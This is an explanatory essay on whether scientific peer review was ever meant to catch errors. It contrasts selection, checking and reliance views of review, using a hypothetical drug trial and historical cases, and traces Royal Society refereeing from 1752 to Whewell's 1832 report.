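# Whether scientific peer review was ever meant to catch errors

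## How peer review works, and what "meant to catch errors" can mean

In peer review, outside experts assess a manuscript and advise an editor or a committee on whether to publish it. The older word for it is refereeing. Nearly all scientific journals now use it, as do many conferences and the bodies that award research grants. Readers commonly take it as a sign that they can trust a paper.

The results of some tests seem at odds with that trust. Researchers have deliberately put mistakes, called planted errors, into manuscripts, sent the manuscripts to reviewers and counted how many of the mistakes they reported. The share of planted errors that a reviewer reports is the detection rate, and it tends to be low. In one test, reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, found on average no more than three of nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

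Many editors say peer review was never meant to find fraud or errors. In 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* retracted a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine that its editor, Richard Horton, called a fabrication. Horton told the *New York Times* that peer review was never intended to detect outright deceit and that anyone who thought otherwise had misunderstood it (quoted in *Surgisphere scandal*, 2020). *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* notes that editors and publishers have long said the same of honest errors, while other people increasingly expect review to keep flawed and fraudulent work out of the literature. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), the historian Melinda Baldwin told an interviewer that what peer review is for depends on who you ask.

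### From submission to correction

Suppose a team has tested a new blood-pressure tablet on 200 patients and sends its write-up to a medical journal. An editor first checks whether the manuscript has too many language mistakes, fits the journal's scope and has some significance for its readers. *An overview of the peer review process in biomedical sciences* describes these checks, and the editor may reject the manuscript because of them without consulting anyone.

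If the editor does not reject the manuscript outright, they invite reviewers, usually two or three people who work on the same subject, according to *Key Factors for Improving Rigor and Reproducibility*. In the most common arrangement, single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the manuscript, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) notes that journals in the social sciences and humanities more often hide the authors' names too. The reviewers normally work separately and without pay. *Publication process*, a guide for authors from the large publisher PLOS, gives around two weeks as the typical time for a report.

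Each reviewer sends the editor comments and a recommendation. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) lists four things the comments should do, in this order: check whether the research meets appropriate standards, so that its findings can count as valid; help the authors; assess originality and broader interest; and assess the fit with the journal.

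The recommendation does not bind the editor. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, told Henderson (*Problems with peer review*, 2010) that her editors made the final decision themselves, and Philip Campbell of *Nature* cited papers his journal had published despite three unfavourable reviews. An editor who wants to keep the manuscript usually sends it back to the authors for revision, sometimes through several rounds. If the editor rejects it, the authors can submit it elsewhere, and large publishers often pass a rejected manuscript and its reviews down to another of their journals.

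Scrutiny continues after publication. Readers write letters to the editor, comment on sites such as PubPeer (where anyone can discuss a published paper) or try to repeat the work. The journal can then issue a correction, which amends the paper, or a retraction, which withdraws it. This process can be slow. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper that started the scare over the MMR vaccine. It retracted part of the paper in 2004 and, as Henderson recounts, the whole paper only in 2010.

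### What a reviewer has in hand

The reviewer of the tablet trial receives a text with tables and figures, and perhaps a supplement. The authors keep the patients' records, and usually also the data file and the scripts (the short programs that turned the data into results). *(Errors in statistical tests)3* observes that reviewers in epidemiology seldom have access to data or code, and realistically would not have time to go through them if they did. *CODECHECK*, which describes a scheme for running authors' code during review, calls the practice rare.

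Some journals do show referees the data. *Scientific Data*, whose papers describe datasets for others to use, is one of them, and its editorial *Let referees see the data* (2016) says this has not overburdened referees. The *CODECHECK* article describes how the editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa asked 41 authors for raw data before sending their manuscripts out for review, and 21 of them withdrew. They may have lost the files, lacked permission to share them, or had something to hide.

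Reviewers can still assess a lot from the text. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* (Schulte, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024), a guide for reviewers of medical research, lists what to assess: whether the design suits the question, how the researchers found their subjects, when and how they applied the treatment, what they measured and what is missing. It also separates flaws that authors can fix, such as a vague description, from those that would require a new study.

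### One paper, four flaws

Suppose the tablet paper has four flaws. Half of the patients got the tablet and half got the usual treatment, and the paper reports that 50 per cent of the tablet group reached a healthy blood pressure, against 38 per cent of the others. But the results table shows 40 successes among the 100 patients on the tablet, which is 40 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is based on only the 80 who finished the course, while the 38 per cent figure is based on all 100 patients in the other group. Counting all 100 patients in each group reduces the tablet's lead from twelve percentage points to two.

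A worse problem is stated openly in the methods section. The treating doctors chose who would get the tablet, and they may have given it to the patients they thought most likely to do well. If they did, the two groups differed before the trial began, and rewording the paper cannot fix that.

The other two flaws can't be seen in the manuscript. Someone swapped the age labels in the analysis script, so the paper reports a benefit for patients over 65 that actually occurred in the younger ones. *Software development skills for health data researchers* warns that a single wrong character can be catastrophic for an analysis, and that such slips have led to numerous retractions and corrections. The last flaw came from a research assistant at one of the clinics, who made up thirty of the final readings and took care that they looked like the rest.

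The invented readings are fraud, meaning deliberate fabrication or falsification. The other three flaws, if unintentional, are errors, meaning honest mistakes in design, analysis, reasoning or reporting. Intent is hard to judge from outside, because a wrong denominator looks the same on the page whether it comes from haste or from a wish to impress. In the Scholarly Kitchen interview, Baldwin recalls the biologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, whom a colleague accused of misrepresenting data in the 1980s. Congress took up the affair and the Secret Service examined her laboratory's notebooks before she was cleared of deliberate wrongdoing. A reviewer with only a manuscript and two weeks can't determine whether a flaw was deliberate.

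Whether a flaw is honest is therefore a separate question from whether a reviewer could have seen it, though people arguing about peer review often confuse the two. The swapped labels are an honest mistake, but they are as well hidden as the invented readings. Horton's defence concerns deceit, so it excuses a reviewer for missing the readings but not the labels. The broader defence that nobody could have seen the flaw covers both. Neither defence covers the denominator or the doctors' choice of patients, which are visible flaws of the kind researchers plant in manuscripts to measure how well reviewers detect errors.

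Even for fraud, the defence needs some qualification. Baldwin could think of no documented case in which review before publication had uncovered fraud, though she thought such cases probably existed and had stayed confidential. A journal editor and a research integrity specialist who commented on the interview both said that reviewers sometimes catch it. The public record makes review look worse at catching fraud than it is, because it includes the scandals that follow when reviewers miss fraud but not the successes that stay in editors' files.

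### Checking a claim and finding it believable

Verification means establishing that a claim is correct by redoing or checking the steps that support it, as a reviewer does by dividing 40 by 100. A plausibility judgment is an expert's opinion that a claim looks credible, given without redoing the work. A reviewer makes one by reading "50 per cent", thinking that this is about what such a drug might achieve, and moving on. Much reviewing consists of plausibility judgments. In *Post-Publication Peer Review*, a columnist in The Rheumatologist admits to not typically repeating authors' calculations and to assuming that real data lie behind their tables and graphs. Henderson draws the line a little differently, saying that reviewers generally have to trust the data but must always check the interpretation.

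Reviewers can catch some errors by judging whether a result is plausible. If the benefit for older patients contradicted everything known about the drug, a good reviewer might ask the authors to recheck their script, but nobody would ask if the swapped result matched expectations. Careful fraud is even harder to catch this way, since the research assistant chose the thirty readings because they looked plausible.

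Soundness is whether a paper's methods and reasoning support its conclusions, regardless of their importance. A holistic judgment is a single verdict on overall quality, in which correctness is at most one of several considerations. An error may not affect that verdict. Augusteijn and colleagues had 800 psychology academics and students rate the quality of a study from its abstract, some versions of which contained inconsistent statistics. Those versions got much the same ratings as the rest. Because the raters saw only an abstract and were asked to rate quality, the result does not show how many would have found the inconsistency if they had been looking for it.

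### Three senses of "meant to"

The claim that peer review was, or was not, meant to catch errors may be about what the founders of refereeing intended, what journals now instruct reviewers to do, or what journals and publishers tell readers they can rely on.

Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, reports that referees in the 1840s and 1850s advised the editor and warned of anything obviously embarrassing, but nobody necessarily expected them to judge whether the findings were true. Baldwin traces the idea that refereeing shows that science is trustworthy to the United States during the Cold War. Because refereeing had no single founding moment, its original purpose depends a good deal on which date one picks.

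Journals now ask reviewers for more than a warning. They typically want to know whether the study addressed its question rigorously, whether the design is sound and whether the discussion goes beyond the data, according to *From novice to expert*, an editorial on how to prepare a review. A reviewer following those instructions should object to doctors choosing who gets the tablet. It is less clear whether the reviewer should also redo a division, although some journals do give instructions on this. *Connecting authors with readers*, written for reviewers at a Korean nursing journal, says that they should look for simple errors in the statistics as well as assess whether the analysis is valid. Even with such instructions, a reviewer cannot check a script they have not received.

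Readers expect still more of peer review. According to *The Peer Review Process*, they need reassurance that a reviewed article is "an accurate addition to recorded science". Many seem to feel reassured. In *Do peer review models affect clinicians' trust in journals?*, Patel, Pierce and colleagues (2017) surveyed junior hospital doctors in London, and 85 per cent of those who answered picked checking that the research "has been conducted correctly" as an important purpose of review. The same share said that whether an article had been peer reviewed mattered to their clinical decisions. Only 178 of the 800 doctors answered, and the researchers advise against generalising from the results.

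Even if these doctors are mistaken, their mistake may create a duty for journals, because publishers encourage the belief. In the focus groups that Severin and Chataway (2021) held with researchers, editors and publishers for *Purposes of peer review*, publishers were the group that expected review to supply a seal of accreditation.

So the three senses can give three different answers about the same flaw, such as the swapped age labels. A referee in 1850 had no duty to find them. A reviewer today is told to judge the analysis but cannot see the script. A doctor who believes someone checked the work may prescribe the tablet to the wrong patients.

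### Three standards for judging review

Each sense of purpose suggests a different standard for judging whether review has worked. Review meets the selection standard if it picks suitable papers and turns away unsuitable ones, which is close to the early referee's task. It meets the checking standard if it finds the errors in a paper, and the reliance standard if it does what journals lead readers to expect of it. These standards match the three senses only loosely, since most journals today instruct reviewers both to help with selection and to do some checking.

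The same report can pass on one standard and do badly on another. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, once described sending 300 reviewers a paper with eight deliberate errors. None of them spotted more than five. One of the 300 replied in a letter to Times Higher Education, remembering that they had told the journal the paper was unpublishable and probably always would be, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments. An editor choosing papers needed nothing more, but as a check for errors the report scores at most three out of eight. This is one person's recollection, and we can't know from it how many of the other low scores came about in the same way.

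Whether the report meets the reliance standard depends on what happens to the manuscript next. If the authors fix the three flaws and a second journal accepts the result, its readers get a reviewed paper that still has at least five errors. The reverse can also happen. A reviewer of the tablet paper who corrects the denominator and then recommends publication has caught a real error but let through a trial that cannot support its conclusion.

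A journal can meet the reliance standard by checking more or by promising less. A note on the tablet paper stating that the reviewers saw neither the data nor the scripts would not fix any flaws, but it would help readers understand what they were relying on. Readers would have to pay attention to it, however, and only 12 per cent of the doctors surveyed by Patel and colleagues ever considered what type of review an article had been through when making a clinical decision.

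## Three views of what peer review is for

In October 1999, *The Lancet* published a study by Stanley Ewen and Arpad Pusztai, who had fed genetically modified potatoes to rats and reported an unexpected effect on the animals' guts. Five of the journal's six reviewers had recommended publication. All six people who reviewed the same research for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called it flawed.

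Horton (2000), in *Genetically modified food*, asked how two well-regarded organisations could disagree so completely. He answered that people had misunderstood peer review, which was only "a crude means of discovering the acceptability – not the validity – of a new finding". If he was right, the two groups of reviewers may not have contradicted each other, since a paper can be both flawed and worth publishing. According to Columbia University's *Publisher's Corner*, the paper's critics objected that the method was fundamentally unsound and that knowledgeable reviewers should have seen it. Horton also admitted that editors and scientists present peer review to the public as a "quasi-sacred process" that helps to make science objective.

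These three points correspond to three views of what peer review is for, each with its own standard for judging it. Horton's answer expresses the selection view, and his critics' objection expresses the checking view. His admission supports the reliance view, under which it hardly matters what anyone intended peer review to do.

### Selecting papers and advising editors

On the selection view, a reviewer's job is to tell an editor whether a paper deserves readers' attention, and the authors are responsible for its correctness. People who hold this view think reviewers lack the evidence and the time to take over that responsibility.

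Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen that "peer review is not set up to detect fraud". Most scientists begin a review by assuming that the authors have described their methods and results truthfully, so they are unlikely to search the data for signs of fabrication. Suspicions are also awkward to act on. A referee can make an accusation in the report, raise it privately with the editor, or recommend rejection without mentioning fraud. But the editor knows who the referee is, and Baldwin thinks many scientists, especially junior ones, would worry about seeming petty or malicious.

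Journals could do without trust only if someone repeated the work. Henderson mentions that *Nature* required an independent repetition of the experiments in a monkey cloning paper before accepting it. *Science* had earlier published work by the South Korean cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk that turned out to be fraudulent. Few journals could ask this of every paper, and it would be unworkable for a trial that followed patients for ten years.

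The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to more extensive refereeing because of the work it would take. A writer covering a journal that regretted publishing a paper had asked him whether better refereeing could have prevented the trouble. In *A Note of Caution About "Reforming the System"*, Harnad (2002) replied that peer review was only experts evaluating one another's work, unpaid and in time taken from their own research, and that there was no "system" to reform. Editors could recruit more referees for each paper, but those referees would then be doing for every manuscript the work that later researchers do anyway for the minority of errors that slip through.

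Suppose, for example, that a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year and that verifying one properly takes 40 hours. Verifying them all would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for twenty people. If other researchers ever build on only 50 of the papers, they can verify those in 2,000 hours, and nobody needs to spend time on the other 950. This calculation leaves out the months that researchers lose when they build on a paper before finding out that it is wrong, which could easily come to more than 40 hours per paper.

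A paper can be good even if its conclusion is wrong. A reader commenting on the interview in The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that many papers have contributed a lot to science even though later data contradicted their conclusions, and that these papers sometimes prompted other researchers to collect that data. A reviewer who rejected every paper that might prove wrong would reject these too.

Some critics of peer review accept part of this case. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes people who expect too much of review, but it grants that reviewers usually judge papers on their quality. That makes peer review better than choosing papers by politics or friendship, even if it lets errors through.

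### Do important errors come to light anyway?

Harnad believed that science deals with the errors reviewers miss. If a wrong finding is not important enough for other researchers to build on, he argued, the error hardly matters. If they do try to build on it, "it will collapse under the weight of further attempts to build on it". He allowed for one exception, that a study might wrongly report finding nothing and so go unchallenged, but he thought somebody would test the idea again if it was promising.

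Some famous errors came to light this way. The chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann claimed in a scientific journal that they could produce nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat the result, which largely discredited it. Baldwin also describes *When Contact Changes Minds*, a paper in *Science* by the political scientists Michael LaCour and Donald Green. It passed review, and nobody realised anything was wrong until a graduate student, David Broockman, tried to replicate the survey methods.

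The LaCour case also shows why nobody can count on this. Most of Broockman's mentors and colleagues discouraged him from looking so closely at the data, fearing he would get a reputation as a troublemaker and struggle to find a job. Gelman (2014) quotes the psychologist Alex Holcombe, who argues that the incentives have worsened as science has sped up. Holcombe says that other scientists contest corrections and journals find them less interesting than new results, so checking old findings has become "a losing proposition".

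Someone who does find an error must then get a journal to act. According to Times Higher Education's *Let's review the peer review process*, even basic errors can be extremely difficult to correct in a reasonable time, and much of the blame lies with journals' attitudes. Even a retraction may have little effect. Harnad attached to his message a newsletter item about John Budd's 1998 study of 235 retracted articles. Other papers had cited them 2,034 times after their retraction, and most of those papers did not mention the retraction.

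These are obstacles to correcting errors that someone has noticed. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, was just as worried about errors that nobody notices. Someone may repeat a study and refute its false finding, as Harnad expected. Someone may instead repeat it and wrongly confirm the finding, which Ioannidis calls a perpetuated fallacy. If nobody repeats the study, the finding remains an unchallenged fallacy. He thought these two kinds of fallacy might make up most of the evidence in several fields, including many areas of psychology, but he offered this as a possibility and did not claim to have counted them.

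A false idea can survive for a long time while people build on it. One of Ioannidis's examples is phrenology, the theory that the bumps on a person's skull reveal their character. Franz Joseph Gall proposed it in 1796. Many people built on it, yet it dominated neuropsychology in the nineteenth century. Harnad did not say how soon a false idea should collapse. Ioannidis accepts that science may approach the truth in the very long run, but he says there is too little evidence to tell how long that will take.

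More recently, Agley, Deemer and Allison (2025) described kinds of error that a field's general progress is unlikely to correct, with examples from research on gardening and obesity. Still, in *Errors in Science*, an essay for general readers, they write that they believe, but cannot prove, that science as a whole has become more rigorous over time. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this, because errors can be counted only after someone notices them. For the same reason, a list of corrected errors cannot show how good science is at correcting them.

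Harnad's claim that unimportant errors do no harm has a different weakness. He counts a wrong finding as harmless if no researcher builds on it, but other people use papers too. Doctors might prescribe the blood-pressure tablet for years because of a trial that nobody repeats. Self-correction works best when a false claim makes other people's experiments fail, as happened with cold fusion, and much less well when the people relying on the claim can't tell from their own experience that it is false. A doctor whose patients do slightly worse than expected would have no reason to suspect the paper.

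### Checking as part of the job

Harnad also said that it was hard to imagine anyone better qualified to evaluate a paper than experts chosen by other experts. The checking view can start from the same premise. Editors can judge whether a paper suits the journal, and readers can decide whether it interests them, but many editors and readers can't tell whether a comparison group is adequate or a statistical method fits the data. If an expert reviewer who could have seen such a flaw doesn't report it, later readers may well miss it.

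In *Should Peer Review Catch Fraud?*, the blogger Neuroskeptic discussed a cancer paper by Shih-Ting Cha and colleagues in *Nature Cell Biology*. The journal retracted the paper three months after publishing it because anonymous commenters on PubPeer had noticed several anomalies, including identical images that supposedly showed different mice. The duplication might have been fraud or a serious mistake in preparing the manuscript, but the evidence was in the paper either way. Neuroskeptic thought that reviewers should spot problems like this, and that if they couldn't, it was unclear what review was for. In a poll of the blogger's Twitter followers, just over half of the 719 respondents agreed that reviewers ought to detect manipulated images. Neuroskeptic called the poll unscientific, and it mainly shows that people who follow science disagree about whether this is a reviewer's job.

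An article in Discover magazine makes a similar argument about Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist who exposed several cases of fraud. The data in the published papers made Simonsohn suspicious, and he used the raw data only to confirm his suspicions. Reviewers therefore had the same grounds for suspicion, and the article says they "dropped the ball". Perhaps they did, but Simonsohn was looking for fraud and could take as long as he liked, whereas the reviewers presumably had no particular reason to doubt the manuscripts.

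Duplicated images are in some ways an awkward example for the checking view, because spotting them takes patience more than expertise. The potato study is a better example, because judging whether its method was sound took specialist knowledge. The same is true of many of the design flaws listed in guides for medical reviewers, such as those that only a new study could fix.

Journals can have someone other than the reviewers do checks that don't need an expert. The *Journal of Cell Biology* screens every image in the manuscripts it accepts, as Rossner explains in its editorial *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*. The editor of *Science* had insisted that such screening would not have found any problems in Hwang's manuscripts. Rossner tried it on a figure from one of Hwang's papers in *Science*, which supposedly showed four different cell lines. Simply adjusting the tones in Photoshop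 revealed that two of the four images were identical.

Finding the duplicate might not have exposed the fraud. Rossner says his journal would have asked for the original data, and might still have published the paper if the authors had claimed the duplicate was a clerical error. But someone in Hwang's laboratory was already desperate to report the fraud, and might have come forward earlier after learning that editors were asking questions.

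This screening also weakens the argument that checking takes too much work. Harnad objected to checking everything in advance, but a journal can limit screening to the manuscripts it has accepted. If it accepts one in five, it avoids four fifths of the work. Rossner's own concern was that every published paper should meet the same standards. After the Hwang affair, a committee had advised *Science* to give special scrutiny to papers that might damage its reputation, and he thought it dangerous to imply that integrity counts only in high-profile papers. He also thought that editors could no longer "hide behind the veil of peer review" or assume that fraud would come out later.

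Some people who think reviewers should check papers doubt that they will start doing so. Neuroskeptic accepts that unpaid reviewers often have no time to look for manipulated images. Scientists can therefore either invest in review, perhaps by giving reviewers formal incentives, or publish what they like and leave quality control to sites such as PubPeer.

### What the label tells readers

People who hold the reliance view care more about how others use the result of peer review than about what reviewers are for. Heesen and Bright (2021) observe in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that journalists often ask whether research has been peer reviewed and treat a yes as enough to make it serious science. Articles for general readers encourage this. A London Review of Books review of *Science Fictions* describes the reviewers' job as judging whether a study's methods, data and analyses are sound and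 whether the evidence supports its claims. From this, a reader could reasonably conclude that someone has checked these things in a peer-reviewed study.

Heesen and Bright give a much more modest account, in which the label "peer reviewed" guarantees only that at least one relatively disinterested expert thought the paper worth showing to the public. Since authors can keep submitting a rejected paper to other journals, almost anything can pass eventually. They also quote Richard Smith, the former *BMJ* editor, who wrote in 2006 that there was little evidence that peer review worked and "considerable evidence on its defects".

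Journals could respond by making the label more accurate or by getting rid of it. In *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review* (2021), Simine Vazire, a psychologist who worked as a journal editor for about a decade, wants to improve review. She says that seeing peer review from the inside shook her confidence in it. She thinks its fundamental goal is to vet every paper thoroughly and fairly. Yet often nobody checks even basic things, such as whether the authors' data and analysis produce the numbers in the paper.

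Vazire wants journals to publish referees' reports and editors' decision letters, without necessarily naming the referees. Referees and editors might take more care if they knew others could read what they wrote, and researchers could study how well review works. She also wants journals to recruit more diverse reviewers, assign specialists to particular parts of a paper, such as the statistics, and use checklists. Wicherts, Kievit and colleagues (2012), in *Letting the daylight in*, had already proposed that scientists review the reviews and that authors put their data online.

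The psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks such repairs are not worth making. In *The rise and fall of peer review* (2022), he compares peer review to a food agency that has someone sniff beef and put an "inspected" sticker on whatever smells all right. This catches some bad meat, but Mastroianni thinks it is worse than no inspection because "it fools people into thinking they're safe when they're not". He suggests that journals print a warning on every paper saying that nobody has really checked whether it is true.

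Mastroianni also argues that scientists don't take peer review as seriously as they claim. When a journal rejects their paper, they usually send it to another one without doing the experiments the reviewers wanted. They rarely ask to see the reviews of a published paper, and they use unreviewed work. This is a broad claim about motives, and scientists might have other reasons for what they do. For example, they can judge work in their own field without knowing whether it was reviewed, which a doctor or a journalist usually can't do. Mastroianni thinks stricter review would not help, because it would make papers duller and scientists more timid.

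Mastroianni's case for abolishing peer review relies on science correcting itself. He calls science a strong-link problem, meaning that progress depends on the best work and bad work does little harm, because better ideas win in the end. Beef safety is the opposite, since one bad batch can poison people however good the rest is. His comparison of peer review to beef inspection therefore fits his view of science only if the harm comes mainly from the sticker, the journal's stamp of approval, and readers would ignore a bad paper without one. He blames that stamp for some of the damage done by Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine. But a frightening claim about vaccines might have spread without any journal's approval, and parents would have been no better placed to judge it.

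Heesen and Bright propose something less drastic. Authors would publish their papers online when they thought them ready, and journals would then review these public papers and collect the ones they wanted to recommend. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this. Journalists and doctors could still look for a journal's approval, which would come later but take account of how other scientists had responded to the paper.

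Heesen and Bright compare keeping review before publication with dropping it, issue by issue, to see which option helps scientists produce more knowledge more quickly. They find that dropping it would do better on some issues, such as how fast scientists share results, and would make no difference on others, including the detection of fraud. They think there is too little evidence to say whether famous scientists would get even more of the attention, or how the change would affect the guarantee that review gives outsiders. Heesen and Bright conclude that present evidence gives no reason to keep the existing system, though they stress how uncertain this is.

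Heesen and Bright's conclusion depends on treating an open question as favoring neither side. A reader who cares mostly about what doctors prescribe could think the guarantee for outsiders outweighs everything else, and would want that question answered before changing anything. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a published reply, makes two further objections: Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of changing over, and they overlook ways review before publication may help avoid bias.

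Both proposals for ending prepublication review rely on other scientists to find errors after publication. In *Towards a more self-correcting science*, Vazire doubts that scientists do this well enough. She argues that the public trusts science partly because of its reputation for correcting itself, and that the many false positives in leading journals suggest science needs better ways to correct its errors. If she is right, dropping review would leave readers depending on another process that works less well than they think.

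### From fraud to error

Defenders of peer review sometimes excuse missed errors with an argument that applies only to fraud. They say that reviewers have to take data on trust and so shouldn't be expected to detect fraud, then wrongly conclude that review isn't meant to find out what is wrong with papers. A reviewer who believes every number in a paper can still see that the numbers do not support its conclusion.

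Henderson, who expects reviewers to check the interpretation, avoids this mistake and gives an example of an error that reviewers could not excuse missing by saying they trusted the data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports are also reviewed, stated that Himalayan glaciers would probably melt entirely by 2035. According to Henderson, any specialist should have noticed this error without seeing any raw data. Baldwin avoids the mistake too. In her interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, she says that almost everyone agrees that review should keep bad science out of print, and fraud is the only thing she says it is not set up to detect.

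The argument from trust does apply to some honest errors. Baldwin recalls the French physicist René Blondlot, who announced in the early twentieth century that he had discovered "N-rays" and seems to have believed it. When others could not replicate his results, the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and removed an essential crystal from the apparatus. Blondlot reported no change in what he saw. A referee reading Blondlot's manuscript could not have run this test. The argument does not apply to every fraud, however, because a figure that Hwang submitted contained one of the signs that something was wrong with his work.

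Critics of peer review make the opposite mistake. The many fraudulent papers in print show that review is a poor way to catch liars, but Mastroianni goes further and calls them "knock-down, real-world data that peer review doesn't work". The criminologist Nachman Ben-Yehuda, whom Heesen and Bright quote, explained the failure to catch fraud by saying that "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". When a reviewer misses a skilful fake, we learn very little about whether the same reviewer would notice an inadequate comparison group.

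Lack of time is therefore the best defence left for reviewers who miss an error visible in the paper, but its strength depends on the error. Dividing 40 by 100 takes a few seconds, but checking 60 images for duplicates means comparing 1,770 pairs. A reviewer who also has to think about the design and the argument could reasonably leave that comparison to software or the journal's staff.

### The facts that would settle it

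Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many errors readers should accept in exchange for faster publication. But much of it depends on facts people can check. The original purpose of review depends on what editors asked of their referees, and a reviewer's duty today depends partly on what journals now ask.

The selection view also depends on reviewers being good at selecting. If their opinions about which papers are interesting or credible turned out to be little better than chance, saying that they were never meant to look for errors would not defend peer review. The view also depends on how often and how soon later research exposes the errors reviewers miss.

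The main question for the checking view is how many visible errors reviewers find, and whether they find more when they are given time and asked only to look for errors. If they do, the low detection rates come largely from how journals set the task. If careful checkers with plenty of time miss nearly as many errors, it makes little sense to blame ordinary reviewers, and Vazire's reforms would probably achieve less than she hopes.

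The reliance view depends on what readers think "peer reviewed" means and what they would do if they knew more. Mastroianni's warning label would help only if it changed what people believed or did. Heesen and Bright themselves call for research on how journalists would behave without review before publication.

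## What referees were asked to do from 1752 to the 1990s

Many accounts of how peer review began seem to be wrong. According to them, Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, launched the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and asked experts which papers to print, and editors have done much the same ever since. If this were true, we could look in Oldenburg's letters to find out what review was originally for.

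But Oldenburg rarely consulted anyone. He ran the journal as a private venture and worked hard to find enough material to fill it. According to Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017), also by Baldwin, he printed whatever interested him, including secondhand accounts of other people's experiments and some of his own correspondence. The story that he invented refereeing seems to come from a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton. Baldwin says they misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

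Stories like this survive partly because they are useful. Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues (2022), in *A History of Scientific Journals*, admit that when they were asking for money to study the Royal Society's archive, they used a similar story, that the scientific journal began in 1665. They found the story more limiting as they studied the archive further.

The early Royal Society looked at some works before publication because its charter let it license books. At least two members of its Council were supposed to read each book before it was licensed. Licensing was part of a state censorship system meant to keep out sedition and heresy, and the society mostly used it to decide which works it wanted its name on. In 1664 it tried to persuade Robert Hooke to cut some speculative passages from *Micrographia*, his forthcoming book of microscope observations. Hooke refused, so the Council made him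 add a disclaimer saying the society was not responsible for them.

### The committee and its disclaimer

In 1751 John Hill, a botanist, apothecary and actor who had failed to get into the Royal Society, published a mocking review of its works. One of his targets was a 1703 paper about catching waterfowl in Ceylon. The hunter waded in up to his neck with a clay pot over his head and pulled the birds under by their feet. Hill solemnly proposed a series of increasingly ridiculous improvements.

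The joke depended on readers assuming that the society had approved whatever appeared in the *Transactions*. Few people realised that the society's secretaries still edited the journal in a private capacity. In 1752 the society gave up trying to explain this and took over the journal.

From 1752, the members of the Royal Society's Council sat as a Committee of Papers and decided what to print. They met about every six weeks, received abstracts of the papers, and had to vote by secret ballot without discussing them. The ban on discussion was meant to stop any one member from swaying the others. It also made decisions hard to contest, since nobody had to give a reason.

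This was a poor way to find errors. A member voting on an abstract could judge whether the subject was interesting and might recognise obvious nonsense, but could not check a calculation that the abstract left out. The rules allowed the committee to consult any fellow of the society with expert knowledge of the subject, but the minute books record only five such consultations between 1780 and 1815. Members probably asked for advice informally more often.

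Most of the sifting happened before papers reached the committee. A paper could be read at a meeting only if a fellow vouched for it, which kept out perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle. This rule also made the committee lenient, because rejecting a paper implied criticism of the fellow who had vouched for it. In the decades around 1800, the society printed roughly two thirds to three quarters of the papers read at its meetings.

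From 1752 until 1957, the society printed a notice at the front of every part of the *Transactions* explaining that the committee chose papers for the importance and singularity of their subjects, or for the way the authors had treated them. The society did not answer for "the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings", which remained the authors' responsibility.

This is about as clear a statement of the selection view as one could find, but the society had its own reasons for refusing to endorse any claim. Its refusal spared it embarrassment if a claim turned out to be wrong, and stopped inventors from using its name to sell things. The notice shows what the society was willing to answer for, but a committee member who noticed a mistake might still have voted against printing the paper.

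The Académie des Sciences in Paris issued official reports on inventions and discoveries, and in the late eighteenth century, according to Fyfe and colleagues, its special commissions thoroughly investigated whether claims were true. So a learned society could already verify claims, at least if it had state backing and a limited number to investigate. The Royal Society knew about the French reports, and published its notice partly to say that it did not do the same.

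Hill's success also shows that the reliance view describes an old habit, since readers treated publication as a sign of approval before the society had a committee to approve papers. The society printed the notice, which was much like the warning label Mastroianni wants on every paper, for two centuries, but people still treated publication in the *Transactions* as an honour. From 1840 the society itself gave fellows who had published there a discount on life membership.

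### The experiment with written reports

In 1830 two fellows attacked the committee in print. The mathematician Charles Babbage published the findings of an earlier reform group, which had wanted members to have enough time to examine papers carefully. The physician Augustus Granville thought the committee lacked the knowledge to judge papers at all. *Science without a Head?*, a thesis by Fullick (2021), quotes his complaint that some members had no claim to any knowledge of the subject. Granville asked how a committee with only one physiologist could have been right to reject a paper by one of the most industrious physiologists in England.

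Both men wanted more competent judges, and Babbage's group also wanted more careful ones. Babbage's fellow reformers hoped to turn the society into a smaller body of active researchers, and a paper in the *Transactions* could then serve as evidence that its author belonged there. Closer examination would make publication a greater honour whether or not anyone repeated an experiment, so wanting better judges did not necessarily mean wanting them to verify results.

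In 1831 William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar who later coined the word "scientist", proposed that two fellows write a signed report on each paper submitted to the *Transactions*, and that the society print the reports in its new journal, the *Proceedings*. He got the idea from French essays that discussed recent research. Baldwin says the reports were supposed to start scientific debates and help fill the new journal. In *Referee Reports*, an introduction to the society's collection, Ferlier mentions Whewell's view that reports could be more interesting than the papers.

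Whewell tried the scheme with John Lubbock, a mathematician who was the society's treasurer. They refereed a paper by the Cambridge astronomer George Airy on a slow, repeating disturbance in the motions of the Earth and Venus. According to Baldwin, they disagreed vehemently about Airy's claims and struggled to write a report both would sign. They eventually signed the eleven-page *Referee's report by William Whewell and John William Lubbock*, dated 12 January 1832, recommending publication and calling the paper the first specific improvement to the solar tables by an Englishman since Halley.

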